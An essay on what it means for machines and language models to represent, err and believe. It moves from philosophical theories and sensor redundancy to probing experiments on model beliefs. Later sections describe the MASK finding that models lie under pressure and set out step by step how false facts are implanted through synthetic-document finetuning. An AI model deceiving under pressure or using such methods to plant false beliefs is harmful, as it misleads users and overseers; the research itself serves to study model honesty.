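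Sloman admitted limits here too. A machine may combine a true belief with a false one, or reason badly from beliefs that are all true. It may also satisfy one desire but frustrate a more important one, as when D takes the right route to deliver a parcel and drains the battery it needs to get back. Sloman also had in mind a machine with its own motives, which he thought existing computers lacked. D's deliveries, for example, matter only to its owner. But he accepted that a machine without its own desires could still understand enough to be a completely obedient servant, so he treated this as a difference of degree.

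### Error for the system itself

Mark Bickhard makes the ability to detect error a condition of representing anything at all. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A state represents something for a system only if it can be true or false for that system.
2. It can be false for the system only if the system could, at least potentially, detect the error.
3. So a state whose errors only an outsider could detect is a representation only for the outsider.

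Bickhard thinks functional theories of content fail this test. They make the truth of a frog's state depend on the history of its ancestors, and a frog cannot compare that history with the pebble in front of it, though an outside observer could.

He objects to Fodor's asymmetric dependence with the example of a cell. A molecule docks on the cell's surface and sets off some useful activity inside. A poison that mimics this molecule sets off the same activity. The poison can do so only because the natural molecule can, but the natural molecule's effect doesn't depend on the poison's. Fodor took this pattern to distinguish errors from correct uses. Yet we can describe everything that happens in terms of function, without supposing that the cell has mistaken the poison for the natural molecule.

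In *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, Bickhard extends the complaint to computers. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S because somebody who already understood "S" defined them that way. Likewise, a programmer who names a variable `room_temp` defines its meaning for people who read the program, but the computer has no access to that definition.

In Bickhard's own account, a system contains a pointer to an action it could take and another to the internal state the action should leave it in. If the system acts and does not reach that state, an assumption about the environment on which the action depended was false. He argues that this account is not circular, because a system can have such pointers, and can fail to reach the state, without already representing anything.

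The account fits machine D well. A link from the kitchen to the storeroom indicates that if D drives in a certain direction, its camera will receive a picture that matches its record of the storeroom. When D hits the wall instead, the picture doesn't match, and D's software can respond to that failure. When a lamp warms machine A, the strip of two metals, the contact opens, but nothing in the device indicates a further result that could fail to occur.

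A failed action shows only that at least one of the assumptions behind it was false. D may have collided because the map was wrong or because the position marker was, so D has detected an error without locating it.

A more serious difficulty is that Bickhard's account limits the content of a state to what the system could check. He holds that the frog represents opportunities for "tongue-flicking-and-eating", not flies. If swallowing a pellet leaves the frog in the same internal state as swallowing a fly, the frog has apparently made no mistake. D has the same problem if a screen in the cellar shows a perfect picture of the storeroom, because D could arrive in the cellar and get exactly the match that its map indicated. Bickhard could answer that later actions might expose the mistake, for instance when nobody comes to take the parcel. He also accepts that his kind of representation never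 picks out a unique object and counts this as a strength. But an owner who wants to know whether D is in the storeroom needs D's state to have a content that can be false even when every check succeeds.

### Davidson's coin

Davidson sets a higher standard in *Rational Animals*, though for belief rather than for representation in general. He argues that nobody can have a belief without having the concept of a belief, and that this concept requires language.

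Davidson imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding no coin. To be surprised, he says, he must not only lose the belief but also be aware of the contrast between what he believed and what he now believes. He must therefore have a belief about his earlier belief, that it was false. This involves the idea of a world that is the way it is whatever he thinks. He holds that a creature needs a stock of beliefs to have any belief at all, and that no creature could have that stock without being open to surprises of this kind.

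His opponent was Norman Malcolm, who described a dog chasing a cat. The cat swerves and climbs a maple while the dog barks up an oak. Malcolm thought we could correctly say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks whether the dog also believes that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which is the same tree, and he doubts that the question makes sense for a creature without language. He grants that attributing beliefs to a dog explains its behaviour and sometimes predicts it. But he says that someone who knew no better might explain a heat-seeking missile in the same way, by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane, and would be wrong even if they were justified.

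Davidson put the word "argument" in quotation marks and conceded that his reasoning could be challenged at several points. Adina Roskies, in *Davidson's Master Argument*, asks what he means by the concept of a belief. If he means what psychologists test when they ask whether a child can attribute a false belief to someone else, then on the usual view children lack the concept until they are about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. If he means only understanding that the world can differ from how one takes it to be, then creatures without language seem to have the concept. In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, infants as young as five months watched someone put two toys behind a screen, one after the other. They looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal one toy than when it revealed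 two. Monkeys also show surprise when something violates their expectations.

Davidson could say that the infants were merely startled, which he distinguished from being surprised. Roskies thinks it is enough that an infant compares what it expected with what it sees and gives priority to what it sees. Machine C already compares its prediction with a reading every five minutes, and it would meet this low standard if an engineer raised the weight of the reading from 0.2 to 0.9, giving the reading priority. Either machine C would then have some grasp of objective truth, or this kind of comparison falls short of what Davidson meant. The second is more plausible, but it means his argument applies only to belief in the full human sense, not to belief-like states.

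### Being wrong without a way to find out

On the opposing view, a simple animal or machine can be wrong without being able to detect the error. *Error detection is not necessary for representation*, a paper in the journal *Mind & Language*, argues that a condition like Bickhard's lacks justification and excludes some representations that researchers have proposed to explain visual illusions. The hollow mask suggests why, because the viewer's visual system keeps misrepresenting it even after the viewer learns the truth. Bickhard could reply that the viewer can detect the error by walking up to the mask and touching it. Whether the system can detect its own error then depends on whether "the system" is the visual system or the whole person.

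This condition has a drawback, which appears if we disconnect D's bumper and camera so that it steers by its map and a count of its wheel turns. D still drives into the kitchen wall for the same reason, but it can no longer detect that anything has gone wrong. On Bickhard's view, the map no longer represents anything for D, so a manufacturer could rid its machines of false states by removing their checks. It seems better to say that D is still mistaken but now has no way to tell, because the map still explains why D hit the wall, and correcting the map would still prevent the next collision.

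In *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, Bielecka and Miłkowski defend a functional theory in which a system detects errors by checking whether its representations are coherent. They argue that such a mechanism makes the truth or falsity of the system's states causally relevant. A computer that compares its summary of free memory with the memory itself will act differently depending on whether the summary is accurate or out of date. Without the comparison, it would act the same way in both cases until some program failed.

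### When two sensors disagree

Engineers often design machines to detect errors by measuring the same thing more than once. Suppose a sensor detects whether a door is open or closed and is wrong 1% of the time. If we add a second sensor of the same kind, and their errors are independent, both are right 98.01% of the time, they disagree 1.98% of the time, and both are wrong 0.01% of the time.

A disagreement proves that one sensor is wrong but not which one, because the two are equally reliable. A machine can still use disagreements by stopping whenever one occurs. It will then act on a wrong answer 0.01% of the time instead of 1%, but it will stop about once in every 50 measurements. Agreement doesn't prove that the sensors are right, since both could be wrong.

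With three sensors, the machine can take a vote.

| Sensors that are wrong | Probability | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.03% | right |
| One | 2.94% | right |
| Two | 0.0297% | wrong |
| Three | 0.0001% | wrong |

The majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and a single sensor is wrong roughly 34 times as often. The vote also helps locate the fault, because when the sensors split two to one, the odd one out is faulty 99% of the time.

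These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If a single cause, such as ice or a mistake in shared software, produces every error, all three sensors fail together. The majority is then wrong 1% of the time, so the extra sensors don't reduce the error rate.

Even a few shared errors make a majority vote much less reliable. Suppose each sensor is still wrong 1% of the time, but a tenth of its errors come from a cause that affects all three. The majority is then wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as before. The chance of all three being wrong together rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and when that happens the sensors agree, so the machine gets no warning. Ariane 5 had a backup for its guidance unit, but both units ran the same software and failed within a twentieth of a second of each other. A third identical unit would presumably have failed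 as well.

A prediction can sometimes take the place of a third sensor. If machine C has two sensors in the same room, reading 20 and 26 degrees, and it predicts 20 with a typical error of half a degree, the sensor reading 26 is more likely to be wrong. But C bases its prediction on earlier readings. If those came from only one of the sensors, and that sensor has slowly drifted from the true temperature, the prediction will have drifted with it, and C will reject the sensor that is right.

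### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Both aircraft had new flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. It pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, appeared too high.

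Every 737 MAX has two sensors for this angle, but Boeing designed MCAS to rely on only one. The US House Transportation Committee (2020), in a fact sheet on a bill to reform aircraft certification, states that this went against long-standing engineering principles and a requirement of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. In both crashes, that one sensor failed and registered a falsely high angle, and MCAS acted on it. The committee's final report, written by its majority staff, severely criticizes Boeing's conduct, but the finding about the sensor does not depend on their judgment. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane crashes* reports that earlier investigations had also traced both crashes to faulty data from a single sensor.

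The sensor malfunction put MCAS in a false state. MCAS received data from only one sensor, so it could not detect the error by comparing sensors, but the aeroplane carried a second sensor that could have exposed it. As with the hollow mask, whether the system could detect its own error depends on what we count as part of it. The crew were also part of the system, and WHYY reports that Boeing failed to install an alert that could have warned them.

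The FAA later required MCAS to read both sensors before the aircraft could return to service, according to World of Aviation. If the sensors disagree, MCAS can stop adjusting the nose and let the pilots fly, even though the comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Ariane 5's main computer could not stop in this way, because the rocket still needed steering and nobody was on board to take over.

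MCAS could also, in principle, have used a check of Bickhard's kind, based on the results of its own actions. Pushing the nose down should reduce the angle of attack, so a reading that doesn't fall afterwards is suspect. This check would catch a sensor stuck at one value but miss one that always reads 20 degrees too high, because its reading would still fall by the expected amount.

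## Applying the checks to a language model

A language model that learns only from text has no sensors to compare with one another. All its information about the world comes from what people have written, and some of that is false.

Sloman considered a machine in almost this position in 1985, when he compared two programs. P1 has television cameras, mechanical arms and a text terminal. P2 has only the terminal, and is the same program without the parts that operate the cameras and arms. Sloman held that P2 could still think about the same world as P1, just as a blind and paralysed person can if they are able to talk and listen. Similarly, palaeontologists can talk about animals that nobody has ever seen, because fossils connect them to those animals. Reports from other agents also provide a connection, although they usually carry less information than a camera.

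Much of this carries over to a language model. In August 2022, for example, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion rights from the state constitution. A causal path runs from the ballots to the count, then to the newspaper reports, the model's training text, the strengths of its internal connections, and its activity when somebody asks about the vote. Any link can fail. A reporter can copy a figure wrongly. A court can also change the law after training ends, which leaves the model with an old record, like the 18 in machine B's memory.

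One part of Sloman's argument is harder to apply to a language model. He required P2's symbols and procedures to be rich enough to support seeing and acting, even though P2 does neither. P2 meets this condition because it is P1 with some parts removed. A language model isn't made that way, so researchers have to find out by experiment how rich its internal states are, as they did with Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board.

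### False statements without false beliefs

A false answer from a language model is not enough to show a false belief, because the model may have guessed. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness. Suppose a model is asked what Kansas voters did, and it gives "rejected it" a probability of 0.55 and "passed it" 0.45. It will answer falsely in about 45 of every 100 conversations, although it gives the true answer a slightly higher probability.

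An easy test is to ask the model the same question in several new conversations. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that each new conversation starts with the model in the same state and with no memory of earlier ones. A firm false belief should produce the same wrong answer nearly every time. But a model may also make the same guess every time, so a consistent answer doesn't prove that it has a belief.

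*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing reward guessing. If a model can't distinguish incorrect statements from facts, learning to imitate text will lead it to produce some incorrect statements. The paper argues that these errors persist because developers tune models to score well on tests, and most tests penalise models for admitting uncertainty.

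Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing is always at least as good as admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses k points, a guess earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). That threshold is 1/2 for a one-point penalty and 3/4 for a three-point penalty. Kalai and colleagues want the field to change the scoring of its main tests instead of adding more tests for false statements. If they are right that current scoring encourages guessing, many of a language model's confident falsehoods are closer to a student's exam guesses than to mistaken beliefs.

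A model may also be playing a part. If somebody asks for a speech by a medieval astronomer, "the sun goes round the earth" fits the speech and correctly describes the astronomer's world. Or the model may have the right information and give a false answer anyway.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests for this last possibility. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues argue that many supposed tests of honesty actually measure accuracy. They first ask the model for its view without pressure, then put it in a situation that encourages it to lie, and compare the two answers. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the benchmark contains over 1,500 examples of six kinds. Some pressure the model to deny a well-known fact. Others ask it to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or stand by something false that it said earlier.

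Comparing the two answers separates honesty from accuracy, which a single answer can't do. A model that says the Kansas amendment passed, both with and without pressure, is honest but inaccurate, and may well have a false belief. A model that ordinarily says voters rejected the amendment, but says under pressure that it passed, has made a false statement that contradicts its own information. A third model might say without pressure that the amendment passed, and say that voters rejected it when pressed to lie, which makes it dishonest but, on that occasion, accurate.

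Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that most of the leading models of early 2025 had a substantial tendency to lie under pressure. The rates may be different for the newer models that have replaced them. The test also has to treat the answer a model gives without pressure as its belief, although that answer is also a statement and could be a guess.

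### Why researchers look inside

With people, researchers can make it profitable to report a belief honestly. Suppose somebody states a probability x that the amendment passed, and we pay 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it did and 1 − x² dollars if it didn't. If the person's real probability is p, the expected payment is

p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)[1 − x²],

which is highest when x = p. Someone whose real probability is 0.7 expects 79 cents for saying so, but only 70 cents for claiming to be certain. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss this method and conclude that it doesn't work on language models, which can't receive money and might not care about it if they could. Developers could reward a model in this way during training, but that would change the model instead of revealing what it already believed.

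Answers alone can also mislead. Sloman described in 1985 how a programmer with extraordinary foresight could store an answer to every question the testers were going to ask. The table would pass all their tests but might fail badly on a new question.

Unlike with people, researchers can read and alter every number inside a language model. The usual tool is a probe, like those used to read the board in Othello-GPT. To look for beliefs, researchers train a probe to tell true sentences from false ones using only the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each sentence.

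A real model has thousands of activations at each step, but two are enough to show the idea. Call them h₁ and h₂, and suppose that training has produced this probe:

score = 2h₁ − h₂

probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

If "Paris is in France" produces activations of 1.5 and 0.5, the score is 2.5 and the probability is 0.92. If "Paris is in Spain" produces −0.5 and 1, the score is −2 and the probability is 0.12. The probe has found a direction in activation space along which true sentences lie further than false ones.

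### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating a state that a probe finds as belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on subjects where the model should be well informed, because true beliefs ought to help explain why the model performs so well. Similarly, Davidson proposed that someone interpreting a stranger's language should start by assuming that the stranger is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

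But accuracy alone is weak evidence. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that classified sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" very accurately, but none of their sentences contained negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, close to chance. The probes had evidently found something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, perhaps how well "Paris" and "capital of France" fit together. Researchers can easily add negations to the training set, but other properties are harder to separate from truth. For example, most settled facts they could use are also easy to check online and widely believed in the West.

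*Coherence* requires the readings to be consistent with each other. A probe that gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.92 should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.08, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test this without knowing which statements are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but the probabilities of odd and even should add up to 1. Coherence isn't enough either, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as one that tracked the truth.

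*Uniformity* requires the same way of reading the activations to work across subjects, from geography to arithmetic. Otherwise, researchers couldn't use the probe on questions whose answers they don't know. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, since the direction for truth could differ even between statements about cities and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a practical condition. A model that tracked truth in many separate ways would have beliefs in some sense, but no single state that a probe could read.

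*Use* requires the model to draw on the state when it produces its output. Researchers can check this by changing the state and seeing whether the output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. If we push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state. The test is harder to apply in general, because what a model does with a belief depends on its aims. A model trying to deceive someone also does better with true beliefs, but it will say different things than an honest model would.

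A probe that only predicts truth therefore falls well short of measuring belief. It may have picked up some other property of the sentences, or information that the model never uses, as the leg-counting classifier may have done. And a probe that labelled every sentence correctly, including those the model was sincerely wrong about, could never find a false belief, because it would never label a falsehood "true". A useful measure has to track what the model believes even when the model is wrong, and one way to test for that is to give the model a false belief on purpose.

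### Implanting false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false claims, mostly using Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. One claim was that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. Another was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C), not 350°F (about 175°C).

Their main method, *synthetic document finetuning*, has four steps:

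1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with supporting details and consequences.
2. Have another language model write about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, and then revise them. The documents average about 500 tokens, which makes 20 million tokens for each claim.
3. Mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages, and put a tag at the start of each synthetic document. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim in conversations about other things.
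4. Train the model further on the mixture, by having it predict the text as it did in its original training.

Slocum and colleagues compared this with two simpler methods. For the first, they wrote 20 persuasive instructions for each claim and used the best one. The second, AlphaEdit, directly changes the connections inside the model that link two ideas, such as cake baking and 350°F.

They tested what they called *belief depth* in three ways. The first was to check whether the model used the false claim in tasks that never mentioned it. For the cake claim, they asked the model for smart oven code, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Both the training and the instructions produced answers that fitted the false claims, but the direct edits mostly did not.

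Next they challenged the models by telling them that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, asking them to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, or having a second model argue against it for four turns. Models that had only received instructions often gave up the claim. The trained models usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model by citing details from the invented world.

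More reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason step by step before it answers, and encouraged it to reason critically for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position during its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one answer about cakes, it mentioned that 350°F was common advice but chose 450°F.

Finally, they used probes to examine the models' internal activations. An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. But it gave much the same result for models that had only received instructions, even though those models easily dropped the claims when challenged. Either the probe was detecting something other than belief, or the instructions had produced a belief too weak to withstand a challenge. In both cases,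 the probe's result alone doesn't show a lasting belief.

Slocum and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They then trained probes to separate true from false, each on 59 of the 60 subjects, and tested each probe on the remaining one. The true implanted claims were a control, because a probe that only detected whether a claim came from synthetic documents would have classified them as false too.

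| Kind of false claim | Example | False claims that the strict probes missed |
|---|---|---|
| An event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | all |
| An event within the period of the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | three of five |
| A subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | none |
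| A gross falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | none |

The gross falsehoods also failed most often under challenge. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity, in place of Newton's inverse square law, used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but recognised that law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it, so it is hard to say that the model simply believed either law. The probability the model gave a claim before training predicted fairly well how deeply training would implant it, accounting for around 60% of the variation on most of the tests.

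Even when the strict probes detect a claim, the model may still believe it. Slocum and colleagues found that one of these probes relied partly on signs of hypothetical situations and of how "normal" a text was. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, which may have helped the probe detect the implanted claims. Conversely, a claim that the probes missed might still differ from real knowledge in a way that a linear probe can't detect.

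### Believing and pretending

A model trained to repeat a falsehood may only be acting as if it were true. Slocum and colleagues checked for this by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true, then giving both models tasks in which the false answer would harm somebody. The pretending model abandoned the claim much more often than the trained model, for both the subtle technical falsehoods and the false events within the period of the training data. The pretending model's aim of avoiding harm led it to use its own information, but the trained model apparently had no other answer to give.

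Another experiment suggests that having a model pretend during training can prevent it from forming a belief. When Slocum and colleagues labeled each training document as synthetic and intended to make models believe something false, the model still learned most of the claims, and the label reduced learning only for the grossly false ones. But when they trained it on conversations in which an instruction told it to *pretend* that a false claim was true, it stopped giving the false answer once they removed the instruction. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers.

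Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid training a model separately on each claim. They trained a single model (Qwen3-8B in most experiments) on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a tag stating its fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge. An answer counted only if it relied on the fact and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning mentioned where the fact came from. The share of such answers to simple questions, which they call the *belief rate*, was 0.09 for the original model and 0.65 after training on 100 facts. It rose by about 0.1 with each further tenfold increase, to 0.86 at 10,000 facts. However, these new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on facts from two public collections.

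These beliefs were shallower than those that Slocum and colleagues' method produces. Sutradhar and Roger also trained models on one fact at a time, and those models resisted contradiction better than the model with the tag. But the model with the tag passed one internal test. The Jacobian lens converts activations from the middle of a model into the words they make more likely. When the original model processed a false fact in the tag, words such as "wrong" and "incorrect" appeared unusually often in the lens's output. After the training, they appeared about as rarely for a false fact as for a true one.

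Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for never mentioning the tag. The belief rate rose again, but they warn that this training makes the rate less trustworthy, because the model may only have learned not to mention its source. The lens is a safer check because the reward didn't depend on it. But Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens to the original model, so it might miss doubt that the trained model represents differently.

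### The dispute over belief

Some researchers reject the word "belief" for language models, whatever the tests find. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's 2022 argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction." They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet people track the truth about many things because that helps them do so. A model might likewise track which statements are true because that helps it predict text.

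The reply shows only that a predictor *could* have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this, and say that if no internal state meets their four conditions, attributing beliefs to language models would probably not be very useful. Later experiments have strengthened the case on coherence and use more than on uniformity. For example, a false claim about cake affected code, safety advice and budgets. But Slocum and colleagues did not alter the direction their probes found to see whether the answers changed, so they have not shown that the model uses the state the probes read.

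The dispute is also partly about what belief requires. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes whether current AI systems have beliefs as controversial, and compares two systems to illustrate the related question of understanding. One predicts how far an object will fall by looking up the time in a table of past observations, and gets 83% of a test right. The other uses the formula d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who equates understanding with performance will prefer the table, while someone who thinks understanding depends on what is inside the system will prefer the formula, because it contains the relation between time and distance.

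The same disagreement arises over the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the Kansas claim. Its answers are strong evidence if belief is a pattern of behaviour, but the probes and the lens matter more if belief requires a certain kind of internal state. Chen and colleagues add that some accounts of understanding also require the right causal history or conscious experience. A text-trained model may have the right causal history through its training data, but no probe tests for conscious experience, and none of these results will persuade someone who makes consciousness a condition of belief.

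Sloman thought it pointless to ask which conditions are necessary for *real* understanding, because the ordinary word isn't that precise. He preferred to list the conditions a machine meets and see what follows from each, an approach that also suits belief.

### The Kansas vote, check by check

The falsehood about Kansas is a good test case because we know exactly where it came from.

The causal path to this state has plenty of room for error, because it runs from an invented description through the synthetic documents to the changed connections in the model. The actual vote didn't produce the claim that the amendment passed, although ordinary reports in the earlier training connect the model to Kansas and its elections. The trained model went on saying that voters had passed the amendment even after being told that its recent training was false. This counts against a proximal reading, on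 which the state means only that many documents reported the amendment's passage, and so is true. If the state meant only that, the model should have stopped saying that the amendment passed, just as a person who hears that a newspaper printed a hoax can still report what it printed without accepting it.

Nothing in the model was broken, and the training made it better at predicting the documents, as intended. This is a difficulty for theories that derive content from the history of selection, because this round of training rewarded the false answer. If the state's function were only to predict those documents, it would be doing so perfectly. It seems better to say that the new claim took over a role the model already had for facts about elections, and that earlier training had rewarded true answers in that role much more often than false ones. The state's content would then come from that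 role, as the invented door on machine D's map gets its content from the rest of the map.

When somebody asks about the vote without supplying a document, the model has no evidence to override, so the error is in its stored knowledge. Slocum and colleagues also gave models the true account as a web search result. This greatly reduced belief in the implanted claims, so the model's prior for the truth was not zero. But a false account from a web search swayed the original model about as much. The correction therefore shows that the model gives a lot of weight to search results, but not that it weighed the evidence well.

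The claim that the amendment passed also has structure, because the model's related answers fit with it. When asked whether the state constitution's protections for abortion had survived, the model answered that the vote had removed them. It added that a six-week ban had taken effect and that high turnout in rural counties had decided the result. These details support one another, so a researcher can ask about one of them to test the rest.

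When somebody asks about the vote that Kansas held in August 2022, the model gives the fictional result without any sign that it is telling a story. This suggests that the model's state is about the real vote, and it is false of that vote. One could still say that the model has accurate information about a fictional vote, because the real amendment was called "Value Them Both" and the synthetic documents called it "Value the Unborn". To correct the state, a developer would have to replace the whole invented account, because changing only the result would leave the invented ban and turnout in place.

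The model did not detect the error on its own. When Slocum and colleagues told it that a different model with false beliefs had written its previous answer, and asked what was wrong, it gave a muddled correction about the six-week ban and repeated that the amendment had passed. When its opponent in the debate objected that such a narrow majority could hardly have such immediate effects, the model explained the objection away. The opponent was arguing from plausibility, but a false account can be plausible too. A web search could have exposed the error, as the second sensor on the 737 MAX could have exposed the fault in the first.
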